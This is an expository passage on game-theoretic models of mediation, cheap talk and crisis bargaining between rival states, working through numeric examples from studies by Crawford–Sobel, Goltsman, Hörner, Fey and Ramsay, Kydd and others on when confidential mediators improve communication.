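With a bias of 1/10 and a severity of 0.5, the sender asks for a response of 0.6 and gets it. It has no reason to exaggerate, because it already gets the response it prefers. The receiver overreacts by 0.1, but it knows the size of the overreaction and has correctly identified the hazard. The ceiling of 0.9 constrains the sender only when the severity is above 0.8. The receiver's loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.0087, less than a third of the 0.0300 it would lose with the best mediator.

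The arrangement fails if the receiver can back out. The receiver can infer from a request for 0.6 that the severity is 0.5, so if it were free to choose its response, it would choose 0.5. The sender would foresee this and ask for more. Firms can agree to arbitration because a court will enforce the decision, but rival governments rarely have anyone who could force one of them to overreact to the other's warnings.

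Goltsman and colleagues prove that an arbitrator should not use noise, which is only a poor substitute for the commitment that the receiver lacks under mediation. Suppose the arbitrator lowered the responses to all severities up to some θ̂ by a small amount δ, to bring them closer to what the receiver wants. To stop the sender from exaggerating, it would have to make the responses to higher reports less predictable. The receiver would gain less than 2*b*δθ̂ from the lower responses and lose at least (2 − θ̂)δθ̂ from the unpredictability, so the loss is always larger when *b* is at most 1/2.

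### How large the gain is

The table shows the receiver's loss when the two sides use each procedure as well as they can. Direct talk here means a single message.

| Bias | Direct talk | Mediation | Reduction from mediation | Binding arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 3% | 0.0087 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | none | 0.0130 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 12% | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 25% | 0.0417 |
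| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 16% | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 4% | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | none | 0.0833 |

The mediator helps most at a bias of 1/4, where direct talk first fails, but even there it removes only a quarter of the loss. States that nearly agree can tell each other most of what matters without help. At a bias of 1/2 or more, the states disagree so much that even an arbitrator with binding powers would ignore the sender and always order a response of 0.5.

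The gain does not rise smoothly up to its peak. Jain and Roy show that if direct talk supports *N* ranges, the difference between the two losses is

(2*N*²*b* − 1)²/(12*N*²).

The gain is zero when *b* = 1/(2*N*²), which gives 1/2, 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. At these biases the lowest range of direct talk is exactly 2*b* long and its midpoint is *b*, so the mildest sender already gets what it wants and a mediator cannot improve on direct talk. The gain is largest where the sender has just lost a range, because the remaining ranges are then too coarse for the degree of conflict. Nobody could measure the bias between two governments precisely enough to tell which side of such a point they were on, so for small biases the practical lesson is that the gain is always small.

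Jain and Roy also consider a bias that depends on an outside fact, such as future demand, which a public study could reveal before the sender speaks. With a mediator, the receiver does best when the study reveals as much as possible. The mediated loss rises steeply as conflict first appears and then levels off, so the receiver does better with a bias that is sometimes small and sometimes large than with one that is always moderate. In direct talk, a vague study can be better because a clear finding of severe conflict could end useful communication.

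### Talking for longer instead

Two governments that cannot find a mediator can still exchange more than one message. In 2004 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that this helps, even though every message is still cheap talk, provided that the receiver talks too. Goltsman and colleagues describe Krishna and Morgan's scheme, which works as follows when the bias is 1/10.

1. The sender says whether the severity is below 0.2 or above it.
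2. At the same moment, the two sides settle by lot whether the talk will go on. For instance, each names a number from 1 to 9, they add the numbers and subtract 9 if the sum exceeds 9, and they stop if the result is 4 or less. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot influence the result.
3. If the sender has said "below", the receiver responds with 0.1 whatever the lot.
4. If the sender has said "above" and the lot ends the talk, the receiver responds with 0.6, the midpoint of what remains.
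5. If the sender has said "above" and the talk goes on, the sender says whether the severity is below or above 0.4, and the receiver responds with 0.3 or 0.7.

A sender with a severity of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. If it says "below", it gets 0.1, for a loss of 0.04. If it says "above", it gets 0.3 with probability 5/9, but with probability 4/9 the talk ends and it gets 0.6, for a loss of 0.09. The expected loss is again 0.04, so it has no reason to prefer either message. In milder cases, the risk of a large overreaction keeps the sender from exaggerating. The receiver's loss is 0.0300, the lowest any mediator could achieve, and the mildest sender gets its ideal response of 0.1.

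This requires both sides to stop when the lot ends the talk. If that happens after an alarm, both would on average do better to keep talking and narrow the range. But if the sender expects this, it no longer faces the risk that kept it honest.

Goltsman and colleagues prove that direct talk over a limited number of rounds can match the best mediator when the bias *b* is at most 1/8, but not when it is between 1/8 and 1/2. To match the mediator, the mildest sender must get the response *b* for certain. In direct talk, this requires that all severities from 0 to 2*b*, and no others, lead to that response. A sender just below 2*b* wants a response of almost 3*b*, so *b* is too low for it by nearly 2*b*. By posing as a graver case and choosing its messages carefully, it could keep the response between 2*b* and (1 + 2*b*)/2. When *b* exceeds 1/8, it prefers every response in that interval to *b*,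 so it exaggerates.

A mediator avoids the problem because it can present some grave cases as minor, and the sender cannot prevent it. In a direct conversation, the sender can see what the receiver is coming to believe and would correct a false reassurance before the receiver acted. Including some grave cases raises the average severity behind the lowest recommendation, so the range of truly minor cases can be much shorter than 2*b*. At a bias of 1/4, that range is [0, 1/6), whereas direct talk would require [0, 1/2].

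Long talk still does better than a single message over part of the range of bias where it falls short of mediation. A second scheme by Krishna and Morgan, which may not be the best possible, conveys some information up to a bias of 1/√8, or about 0.35. Goltsman and colleagues knew of no direct conversation that conveys anything above that bias. They had not proved that talk of unlimited length falls short of mediation, though their reasoning suggests it does.

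Much of the mediator's advantage in the table is therefore only over a single message. Rival states with a working hotline and some patience might get part of it without a mediator. When the bias is between 0.35 and 0.5, the only known substitute for a mediator is a noisy channel, but the gain is at most about 9 percent of the loss.

### When the receiver has only two options

In the Crawford–Sobel model the receiver can fine-tune its response, but some decisions are binary, such as whether to evacuate a city. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) prove in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* that if the receiver has only two possible responses, a mediator cannot give either side more than it could get from long direct talk.

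When only two responses are possible, the sender cares only about the probability of each. Whenever it wants an evacuation, it will send whichever report makes one most likely, so a rule that gives it no reason to lie must assign the same probability of evacuation to all of these cases. The same goes for all the cases in which it wants the city to stay put. The only useful thing the mediator can learn is therefore which of the two responses the sender prefers.

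If the receiver benefits from acting on the sender's preference, the sender can state it and the receiver can follow it, and no other arrangement is better for either of them. If the receiver does badly by acting on it, no mediation rule can convey any information. The hazard-and-failure game is an example of the second case when general precautions are removed from the receiver's options. The sender then prefers the joint response whatever it has discovered, so no amount of noise can make its reports informative.

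However, a mediator can help if the receiver has a third option. In an example by Arieli and colleagues, there are three equally likely states and three responses, and the sender and the receiver prefer different responses in every state. A mediator that tosses a coin between the two preferred responses gives each side an expected payoff of 1/2. Both get less in any direct conversation, however long. So when a mediator is available, it matters whether the receiver can take partial measures, such as moving hospital patients first or patching only the most exposed systems.

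When the receiver has only two possible responses, a mediator may still be useful to a third party. Arieli and colleagues describe a game in which an outsider benefits only when the receiver acts without need, which neither the sender nor the receiver wants. The outsider could be a neighbouring country that is safer whenever the receiver takes precautions. In direct talk the receiver never acts without need, because a sender that knows there is no danger can always avoid raising the alarm. A mediator can recommend action whenever the danger is real and in half of the cases where there is none. Two out of three recommendations are then justified, which is just enough for the receiver to follow them. The neighbour benefits, but the sender and receiver would have no reason to hire that mediator.

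The same paper cites earlier results showing that when three or more senders know about a hazard, direct talk over private channels can achieve anything a mediator could. Mediation therefore matters most when only one state has the information.

### When the bias is not constant

So far the sender has wanted a response that is stronger than the receiver would choose by the same amount at every severity. A sender might instead want every response to be 20 percent stronger. The two sides then agree about trivial hazards and disagree more as hazards get worse.

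*The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022) shows that a mediator adds nothing when the sender's bias grows steadily with severity and vanishes at some point on the scale, because a single direct message can then be as good for the receiver as any mediation rule. The message can be very precise near the point of agreement. With the 20 percent bias, the boundaries between the ranges it can report fall at about 0.42, 0.18, 0.07 and so on, endlessly towards zero. The mildest sender gets exactly what it wants, which is the mark of an optimal arrangement. The result holds however large the average conflict is, so strong average disagreement between two states does not by itself show that they need a mediator.

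At the other extreme, a sender wants the same response however severe the threat is. If it always wants the strongest possible reaction, its warnings are worthless even with a mediator. But a government might instead want its rival alarmed enough to patch its software, though not enough to cut all network connections. In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2026) work out when a mediator helps such a sender.

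They illustrate it with a seller whose product suits either general users or specialists. There are three potential buyers, two general users and one specialist, and each buys if they think there is at least a one in three chance that the product suits them. Suppose all three start out thinking there is a one in six chance that it suits specialists. Then only the two general users buy. The seller only wants to sell as many as possible, and direct talk never gets it more than two sales on average.

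A mediator can do better by using three messages:

| Seller's report | "General" | "Mixed" | "Specialist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits general users | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Suits specialists | 0 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

After "mixed", the chance that the product suits specialists is one in three, so all three users buy. After "general", the two general users buy, and after "specialist", only the specialist buys. Either report brings the seller an average of 2.25 sales, so the seller has no reason to lie.

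The scheme needs the message "specialist", even though it loses the seller a sale. If a report that the product suits specialists always led to "mixed", the seller would make that report every time and "mixed" would lose its meaning. Corrao and Dai express the honesty condition as a zero covariance between the receiver's beliefs and the sender's payoff. The payoff may vary between messages, but no state may systematically lead to beliefs that are better for the sender. Direct talk has to meet a much stricter requirement, that every message in use brings the sender the same payoff.

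A mediator can therefore help only if the sender's payoff rises and then falls as the receiver's beliefs move in some direction. The sender must like one belief fairly close to the starting point better than the result of direct talk, and another further along less than that result. The second belief gives the sender a reason to be honest, and because it is further away, the mediator needs to use it only rarely. In most cases with a finite number of responses, this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. A government that wants its rival alarmed but not panicked may satisfy it, depending on what the rival believes at the outset, but a government that always gains from more alarm does not.

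Corrao and Dai also compare mediation with a procedure in which the mediator can check the facts. The seller in the example would average 2.5 sales with verified reports, so mediation without verification gives half the improvement over direct talk that verification would. They prove that, for senders of this kind, whenever verification would do better than direct talk, it would also do better than the best mediation of unverified reports.

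## Confidential mediation when both states hold secrets

In the models so far, only one side has a secret. Rival governments usually both have secrets, since neither knows how strong the other's forces are, how much the other would lose in a fight, or how badly a recent failure has hurt it. A mediator then hears a private report from each state, and what it tells one can depend on what the other has reported. Whether this helps depends on what the secrets are about.

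### A contested prize

In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani study two states that dispute a prize, such as territory or the income from an oil field. Each state is either strong or weak and knows only its own type. The states can divide the prize peacefully, or either can start a war, which destroys part of it. Here θ stands for the share of the prize that survives a war, rather than the severity of a hazard as before. In a war, two states of equal strength each expect half of what survives. A strong state that fights a weak one expects more than half of the original prize, even after the destruction.

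Let the prize be worth 100 and θ be 0.7, so a war leaves 70. Suppose that a strong state always beats a weak one and that half of all states are strong. A strong state gets 70 from fighting a weak opponent and 35 from fighting a strong one. A weak state gets 35 against a weak opponent and nothing against a strong one.

War always wastes 30, so some division is better than war for both sides, but the states may fail to find it. A strong state that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 from fighting and will refuse an equal split. If no information passes between them, the best they can do is a fixed 70–30 division. The state offered 30 refuses whenever it is strong, so peace results only half the time.

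### What the mediator hides, and when it quits

The mediator meets each state in private and asks whether it is strong, a practice known as shuttle diplomacy. It then either proposes a division or quits. Each state remains free to reject the proposal and fight, and if the mediator quits, they fight anyway. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, give the rule that makes peace most likely with these numbers:

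- If both states report that they are weak, the mediator proposes an equal split.
- If one reports that it is strong, the mediator proposes 70–30 in its favour with probability 5/8 and an equal split otherwise.
- If both report that they are strong, the mediator proposes an equal split half the time and otherwise makes no proposal.

War breaks out only when both states are strong and the mediator quits. This happens with probability 1/8, so the probability of peace is 7/8.

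The mediator's threat to quit keeps weak states honest. A weak state that admits its weakness gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it gets an average of 62.5 against a weak opponent. It gets 50 against a strong opponent half the time, but otherwise the mediator quits and the weak state loses everything in the war. This also averages 43.75, so the weak state gains nothing by lying. If the mediator never quit, lying would get it an average of 56.25.

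The mediator also has to stop strong states from attacking weak ones, which it does by sometimes hiding that a state is weak. When a strong state is offered an equal split, its opponent may also be strong, or it may be a weak state for which the mediator randomly chose the equal split. The chance that the opponent is weak is 3/7, so the strong state's expected payoff from fighting is (3/7) × 70 + (4/7) × 35 = 50. The proposal also offers 50, so the strong state can do no better than accept. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight, because it would expect to get 70.

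A strong state also cannot gain by posing as weak to find out more. Its best option would then be to reject every proposal and fight, which yields an average of 52.5, the same as it gets by being honest.

### Comparison with a peace conference

Suppose instead that the two states announce their types to each other at a conference, and that a public lottery decides whether the conference produces a proposal. A weak state that admits its weakness to a strong opponent now always gets 30, and one that bluffs a weak opponent always gets 70. Bluffing is now more attractive, so the conference must fail more often when both sides claim to be strong. By the formulas of Hörner and colleagues, it must fail four times in five in that case, and the overall chance of peace is 4/5.

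| | Both weak | One strong | Both strong | Chance of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | equal split | 70–30 | equal split 1/5 of the time, otherwise war | 80% |
| Mediator | equal split | 70–30 5/8 of the time, otherwise equal split | equal split 1/2 of the time, otherwise war | 87.5% |
| Binding arbitration | equal split | 62.5–37.5 | equal split 1/2 of the time, otherwise war | 87.5% |

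The same formulas imply that weak and strong states would prefer different procedures. A weak state averages 43.75 with the mediator and 40 at the conference, while a strong state averages 52.5 with the mediator and 54 at the conference. Both rivals would choose the mediator if they had to decide before knowing their own strength, but a government that already knows it is strong has some reason to insist on meeting its rival face to face.

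The comparison is with a single exchange of announcements. Simulations by Hörner and colleagues suggest that a second round would not help, but they have not ruled out that much longer talks could do as well as a mediator.

The mediator's advantage also depends on how common strong states are. With θ at 0.7, the mediator beats the conference only if between 40 and 57 percent of states are strong. Above that range, a strong state is so likely to face another strong one that it accepts an equal split, and there is no war to prevent. Below it, a strong state offered an equal split would think its opponent so likely to be weak that it would reject the offer, even though the mediator hides the opponent's strength.

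Casella and colleagues give the rule for the case where one state in three is strong. If one state claims to be strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes a 70–30 split three times in four and otherwise quits. If both claim to be strong, it always quits. The probability of peace is 7/9, which a conference could match. Peace is less likely than when half the states are strong, because a weak state has more to gain from bluffing when its opponent is probably weak too.

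If war destroys more than a third of the prize, the mediator must also hide an opponent's weakness from a state that says it is weak. Otherwise a strong state could pose as weak, infer from a proposed equal split that its opponent was weak, and attack. The mediator prevents this by sometimes proposing an unequal split to two weak states. With this approach, mediation does better than a conference whenever there is any risk of war.

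### Why the proposal needs no enforcement

An arbitrator with the power to enforce its awards could not bring about more peace than this mediator. In the example, the arbitrator would always award a strong state 62.5 against a weak one. The strong state would learn from this award that its opponent was weak, and if it were free to refuse, it would go to war for 70. The mediator cannot enforce 62.5, so it proposes 70 five times in eight and 50 the rest of the time, which averages 62.5.

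A strong state accepts either proposal, 50 or 70. The mediator's rule gives it 52.5 on average, the same as fighting from the start. When the mediator proposes 70 or quits, the strong state gets exactly what fighting would have brought, so it must also break even when the proposal is 50. Hörner and colleagues prove that mediation and arbitration are equally effective throughout their model, provided that the mediator quits when its rule requires it.

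In the Crawford–Sobel model, by contrast, a binding arbitrator did far better than any mediator. One reason for the difference is that states in the prize model care only about their average share, so a gamble between 70 and 50 does them no harm. With the squared losses of the Crawford–Sobel model, every random draw does some harm. The arbitrator in the prize model is also weaker in that it cannot force a state into arbitration.

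A mediator can hide information only by meeting the states separately and keeping their reports confidential. A chair who hears both sides in the same room can do no better than the conference. Hörner and colleagues point out that the World Trade Organization's rules for settling disputes require this openness between the parties.

### When the secret is the cost of war

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, find no advantage in a mediator when each state's secret is its own cost of fighting. In their example, one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for part of a prize. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 and the demanding state would win a war with probability 0.4, at a known cost of 10. The other state's cost is 10 or 50 with equal probability, and only that state knows which. It therefore expects 50 from a war if its cost is low and 10 if its cost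 is high.

The first state can demand 50 and be sure of getting it, or demand 90, which the opponent will accept only if war would hurt it badly. Demanding 90 succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a war worth 30 to the first state. That averages 60, so the first state demands 90 and risks war.

Talking does not help, because a high-cost state has a reason to lie. If it admits its cost, its rival will demand 90 and leave it 10, but if it claims a low cost, its rival will demand 50 and leave it 50. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator who might pass the information on. If the mediator never passes it on, the state can safely be honest, but its rival learns nothing.

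Fey and Ramsay generalise this to any form of crisis bargaining in which a state can always choose war over a settlement. If the mediator has no information of its own and cannot change the payoffs, the possible outcomes are exactly those of direct talk, whether or not it favours one side and however often it carries messages back and forth.

The proof shows how two states could replace the mediator. They announce their costs openly and jointly draw a lot that neither can control, as in Krishna and Morgan's scheme for longer talks. They then use the lot to pick a settlement as the mediator would have. If either state departs from that settlement, both refuse to ratify the bargain, and they go to war.

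This openness does no harm because what a state can gain from a war depends on its own cost and not on its rival's, so learning that the rival would find war costly doesn't make fighting more profitable. In the prize model, by contrast, learning that the rival is weak raises the value of fighting from 52.5 to 70, so a mediator can help by hiding the weakness.

The weakest step in the proof is the threat to fight. Both states might prefer the altered bargain to a war, and they reject it only because each expects the other to reject it. Governments in that position might well reconsider.

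A mediator can still help with secret costs if it has independent knowledge. Fey and Ramsay cite the American envoy Robert Gates, who shared American intelligence and the results of war games with both India and Pakistan on his 1990 mission there. By the same reasoning, they say, an international organisation that monitors what states do may be able to help, but one that relies on what governments choose to tell it cannot solve this problem merely by acting as a go-between.

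Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, argue that private meetings also let a mediator help each party gradually discover how much a settlement is worth to it. In their model, this always makes an efficient settlement possible, but a single round of mediation may not.

### Information as the reward for reporting

The states in these crises either settle or fight. In many other situations, each side chooses its own course of action and would like to know what the others will do. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (6 November 2026), Dai and Merotto study such situations with any number of players. Each player has a private type, reports to a mediator in confidence and receives a private recommendation. Each player wants to do more when the others do more.

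Their main application is price competition. Each firm wants its rivals to charge more, because it then gains customers, and wants to raise its own price when they raise theirs.

Suppose each firm's secret is its production cost. A high-cost firm wants to charge a high price, but it gains less than a low-cost firm when rivals charge high prices, because it earns less on each extra customer. Dai and Merotto call such preferences misaligned and prove that no mediator can then elicit anything useful, however the costs are distributed. Firms will follow the mediator's recommendations only if those that report high costs face higher rival prices on average, because prices tend to move together. But for firms to report honestly, the higher rival prices must go to the low-cost firms, which value them most. Both conditions can hold only if a firm's report doesn't affect the prices it can expect from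 its rivals, and then the firms act as they would without a mediator.

The result changes if each firm's secret is the strength of demand for its product. A high-demand firm wants to charge more and gains more when its rivals charge more, so preferences are aligned. Every firm is still tempted to claim high demand to push up its rivals' prices, but the mediator can reward a report of low demand with information.

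The mediator asks each firm whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If any firm reports high demand, the mediator announces "red". If all report low demand, it sometimes announces "blue" and otherwise "red". A firm that reported low demand learns from "blue" that all the others did too, and can set its price accordingly. A firm that reported high demand always hears "red" and learns nothing from it. Reporting high demand therefore leads rivals to set higher prices, while reporting low demand gives the firm a better idea of what those prices will be.

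In this model, the information a player receives after making a report is worth half the variance of the recommendations that may follow. This value is the same for every true type, so the mediator can use information much as it would use money. But the mediator can provide only a limited amount, because the players must also want to follow the recommendations.

Aligned preferences are therefore not enough. When everyone is tempted to exaggerate, the lowest type must also be far enough below the average, or the information it gains will not make up for what it loses by reporting honestly. Dai and Merotto illustrate the limits with firms that invest in a new technology. A firm's return on its investment depends partly on its own productivity and partly on how much the others invest, and the firm also benefits directly from the others' investment.

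Suppose productivity ranges from 0 to 2 with an average of 1, and the direct benefit is 0.05 per unit of the others' average investment. By their formula, a mediator can help only if the others' investment has a weight between about 0.14 and 0.36 in a firm's return. If the weight is smaller, knowing about the others is not useful enough to serve as a reward, and if it is larger, each firm has too much to gain from misleading the others into investing more.

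A few extreme types can make communication possible where it would otherwise fail, but the benefit is then small and shrinks as those types become rarer.

The reward also requires confidentiality, because in a public exchange what a player learns from the others doesn't depend on what it said. In the price example with secret demand, public announcements convey no information even when a mediator could help, provided that firms never sell below cost. A mediator also can't promise to tell everyone everything, because a player would then learn just as much after lying. Excluding some players makes honest reporting harder to sustain, since the mediator has less information to offer and the temptation to mislead is unchanged.

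Each competing firm's secret concerns only its own payoffs, as in Fey and Ramsay's model of states, but a mediator can sometimes do better than public talk. Fey and Ramsay's states can enforce an openly agreed plan by threatening war if either side departs from it. Competing firms have no such threat, so the outcome depends on what each firm knows when it sets its price.

### States that trade incident reports

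Dai and Merotto write about competing firms, so applying their results to governments is an inference. Suppose several states report security incidents to a common body and then decide how much to spend on precautions. Suppose also that each finds precautions more worthwhile when the others take them too. If the states with the worst incidents also gain the most from the others' precautions, their preferences are aligned. The body could then use information about other members' incidents to reward honest reports.

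The mediator should choose which reports to reward based on how states are tempted to misreport. If states want the others to take more precautions, they will be inclined to exaggerate, so the extra information should go to those that report minor problems. But the others' precautions may hurt a state, for instance by cutting its network links. States will then be inclined to play down their incidents, so the information should go to those that admit serious ones, as long as preferences are still aligned.

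Requiring a state to file a report before it can see the others' reports would not be enough, because it could file a trivial one to gain access. What a state learns has to depend on what it reports. A body that sent every report to all its members could not offer this incentive.

Rivals in a race may have misaligned preferences. Suppose two states are deciding how fast to deploy a new technology, and each speeds up when the other does. The state with the more promising system wants to go faster, but it may also lose more if its rival speeds up. If that extra loss is large enough, the model implies that no confidential body could get either state to reveal anything useful about its progress.

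The model also assumes that one player's secret reveals nothing about another's. But two states that run the same faulty software will often have related incidents, so a body that received both states' reports could check one against the other.

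## What the mediator must be trusted to do

The mediators described so far keep their reports secret, follow their announced rules and have no stake in the outcome, and both states know this. Two governments choosing a real mediator would have to judge each of these qualities separately, since a discreet mediator may still bend its rule and an impartial one may still leak. The hazard-and-failure game, in which the mediator turns half of all reports of a shared hazard into reports of an embarrassing failure, gives a rough idea of how much unreliability an arrangement can tolerate.

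### Keeping reports secret

Suppose the sender thinks its original report has a probability λ of leaking to the receiver before the receiver acts. A sender that admits a failure gets 130 if the report stays secret and 10 if it leaks. A sender that hides the failure behind a false claim of a hazard averages 105 without a leak and gets 80 with one. The sender does at least as well by admitting the failure only if 130 − 120λ is at least 105 − 25λ, which means the probability of a leak can be at most 5/19, or about 26 percent.

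The game ends as soon as the receiver has acted, so that margin is less generous than it seems. A real rival could exploit a leak years later, and a 3 percent chance of a leak each year becomes a 26 percent chance over ten years. The mediator must also never reveal which messages it altered, because that would amount to leaking the reports.

### Keeping to the rule

Suppose the mediator receives a report of a shared hazard, but under the rule its coin toss means it must report a failure instead. If it follows the rule, the receiver takes general precautions, worth 60 to the sender and 100 to the receiver. If it breaks the rule and passes on the warning, the sender gets 110 and the receiver 120. A mediator that cares about the two states will therefore want to break the rule. If it always did so and neither state suspected anything, the sender would average 120 and the receiver 105, compared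 with 107.5 and 100 under the rule.

The harm comes from the states expecting the mediator to ignore the coin. If the receiver thinks that more than 70 percent of hazard reports get through, it exploits every admission of failure, and honest reporting breaks down. The receiver must therefore believe that the mediator ignores the coin in at most 40 percent of the cases where the coin requires it to alter a warning.

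It also matters whether the sender believes the receiver trusts the mediator. If the sender thinks there is more than a 5/12 chance that the receiver distrusts the mediator, it will hide its failures, even if the receiver trusts the mediator completely.

The same temptation arises in the Crawford–Sobel model. With a bias of 1/4, the best rule requires the mediator to answer one in ten of the graver reports with a recommendation of 1/4, although the average severity in those cases is 7/12. If the receiver expects the mediator not to follow this rule, it will take the lower recommendation to mean that the case is minor and respond with 1/12. A sender at the boundary of 1/6 wants a response of 5/12, which is closer to 7/12 than to 1/12, so it exaggerates.

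Mitusch and Strausz (2004) argue in *Mediation in Situations of Conflict and Limited Commitment* that a mediator helps mainly by providing commitment. A receiver that could bind itself in advance to a response for each report could imitate any mediator and would not need one. Their example is Kofi Annan, the UN secretary general, who flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and returned with a deal on weapons inspections that direct talks had failed to produce. The United States had kept the right to reject the deal and took two days to review it. They argue that if the United States had been able to commit itself fully, it could have promised to act just as Annan did and reached the same deal without a mediator.

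It is doubtful whether diplomats can make this kind of commitment. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) objects that the mediator in such theories "is really an automaton". To keep the parties honest, it must sometimes let a conflict happen after learning enough to prevent it, and nobody would believe a mediator who wants peace would do so. Hörner and colleagues, whose mediator must sometimes quit, concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if such a commitment is hard to enforce. Casella and colleagues are more hopeful about professional mediators, who have long-term reputations to protect.

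But a reputation for following a random rule is hard to earn, because a single message can't show whether the mediator followed it. Even if the sender always found out afterwards which message the mediator had sent, it would need nearly 40 hazard reports to tell a pass-through rate of 0.7 from the promised 0.5, allowing a 5 percent risk of a false accusation and a 20 percent risk of missing a real breach. Two states may not exchange that many serious warnings in a generation. Using a machine would remove the temptation to break the rule, but both states would have to be sure that it was running the program they had inspected.

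### Kydd's case for a biased mediator

Diplomats usually recommend a mediator that favours neither side. Kydd argues that this is bad advice when the mediator's task is to tell one state, the listener, how willing its rival is to fight. His argument runs as follows:

1. Wars can start because a state misjudges its rival's resolve. If it knew the truth, it would concede just enough to keep the peace.
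2. The rival has a reason to bluff, and it will bluff to a mediator as readily as to its opponent. The mediator therefore needs its own source of information, such as an intelligence service.
3. Nobody can check what the mediator says, and it pays no penalty for lying.
4. If the mediator says that the rival is resolute, the listener concedes more and war becomes less likely, whether or not the statement is true.
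5. A mediator that cares only about preventing war will therefore always say that the rival is resolute, and the listener will learn nothing from it.

Kydd's example values show how strong the temptation is. The listener holds 60 of a prize worth 100 and the rival holds 40. The listener would win a war with probability 0.4, at a cost of 30. The rival's cost of war could be anything from 0 to 40, and the rival prefers war to the status quo if that cost is below 20. The mediator has a clue about whether the rival's cost is above or below 20, and the clue is right 60 percent of the time.

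If the listener believes the mediator, it will offer the rival 50 after hearing "reluctant" and about 58 after hearing "resolute". When the mediator's clue points to a reluctant rival, the risk of war is 20 percent if the mediator tells the truth and 3 percent if it lies. When the clue points to a resolute rival, the risk is 5 percent if the mediator tells the truth and 30 percent if it lies. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore say "resolute" in both cases.

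A mediator that wants to avoid war but also wants the listener to keep as much of the prize as possible will not urge needless concessions, so the listener can believe its warnings. Suppose that a weight of 1 on the listener's share means the mediator values the prize exactly as the listener does, and that war also costs the mediator 30. With these numbers, the mediator is honest if its weight is between about 0.78 and 1.38. A mediator with a lower weight exaggerates the rival's resolve in order to prevent war, while one with a higher weight plays down the danger to spare the listener a concession that the listener would want to make.

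Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe the warning, and Haig later admitted that his sympathies were with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. These cases only weakly support the claim about neutral mediators, because Haig favoured the opponent of the side he was warning. Kydd also acknowledges a dispute over whether Russia was still on Serbia's side by then.

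### Replies to Kydd

Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues dispute the premise that a mediator can lie without consequence. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, they argue that democratic governments suffer more for deceiving the parties because their news media are more likely to expose the deception. A neutral democracy could then be a credible mediator.

Kydd himself reached a different conclusion about another kind of uncertainty. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) considers two parties that would both gain from cooperating, but each fears that the other will exploit it. The mediator knows something about how trustworthy they are. A mediator that wants only cooperation will vouch for everyone, so the parties will learn nothing from its assurances.

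To be credible in a single encounter, the mediator must prefer no deal to a deal in which either side exploits the other. A mediator that values cooperation at 1, exploitation at −2 and no deal at 0 will vouch for a party only if it thinks the party has at least a two in three chance of cooperating. A mediator that would be glad to see one side exploit the other would vouch for that side however unlikely it was to cooperate. If the mediator expects to deal with the parties again, concern for its reputation can offset a small bias but not a large one.

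Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, uses a model much like Kydd's first one and finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. He calls a mediator impartial if its preferred settlement lies between the two under negotiation. Such a mediator cares about the terms as well as peace, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care about the terms.

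*Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca 2023) describes a third model, published by Smith and Stam in 2003, in which war is a series of battles over territory. Each side has its own estimate of its chances in the next battle and thinks the other's estimate is wrong. Smith and Stam found that biased mediators were ineffective. But their biased mediator does not mind war, and Kydd points out that they did not consider one that favours a side and also sees war as harmful.

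| Model | What the mediator wants | Is it credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Kydd, on resolve | only peace | no |
| Kydd, on resolve | peace and a good deal for the listener | yes, within limits |
| Rauchhaus, on resolve | peace and a settlement between the two on offer | yes, under some conditions |
| Smith and Stam, on military power | only peace | no |
| Smith and Stam, on military power | only one side's gain | no |
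| Kydd, on trust | only cooperation | no |
| Kydd, on trust | cooperation, but no deal rather than exploitation | yes |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the definitions are compared. A mediator that wants peace above all else is not credible in any of these models.

### When the mediator only handles reports

All these mediators start with their own information and say whatever suits them. Salamanca doubts that it is realistic to assume they have such information, because an outsider usually learns about a government's resolve by talking to that government. He suggests that Haig's view of British resolve, for example, came from Margaret Thatcher's administration.

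Fey and Ramsay showed earlier that if a mediator learns each side's costs or resolve from the parties themselves, its reports add nothing to direct talks, whatever its bias.

The mediator in Salamanca's model knows only what the sender reports and is bound to an announced rule, so its sympathies can affect only the choice of rule. In the standard Crawford–Sobel model, it would choose the same rule whichever side it favored, because the rule that is best on average for one side is also best for the other. Its sympathies do affect the choice if the receiver reacts to information much more sharply than the sender would like.

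For example, suppose a hazard is equally likely to be minor or grave. The receiver wants to respond with 0 to a minor hazard and 1 to a grave one, while the sender wants responses of 0.2 and 0.4. Direct talk conveys nothing, because when the hazard is grave, the sender prefers a response of 0 to a response of 1 and so calls it minor. The receiver therefore always responds with 0.5. The receiver's loss is 0.25, while the sender's is only 0.05.

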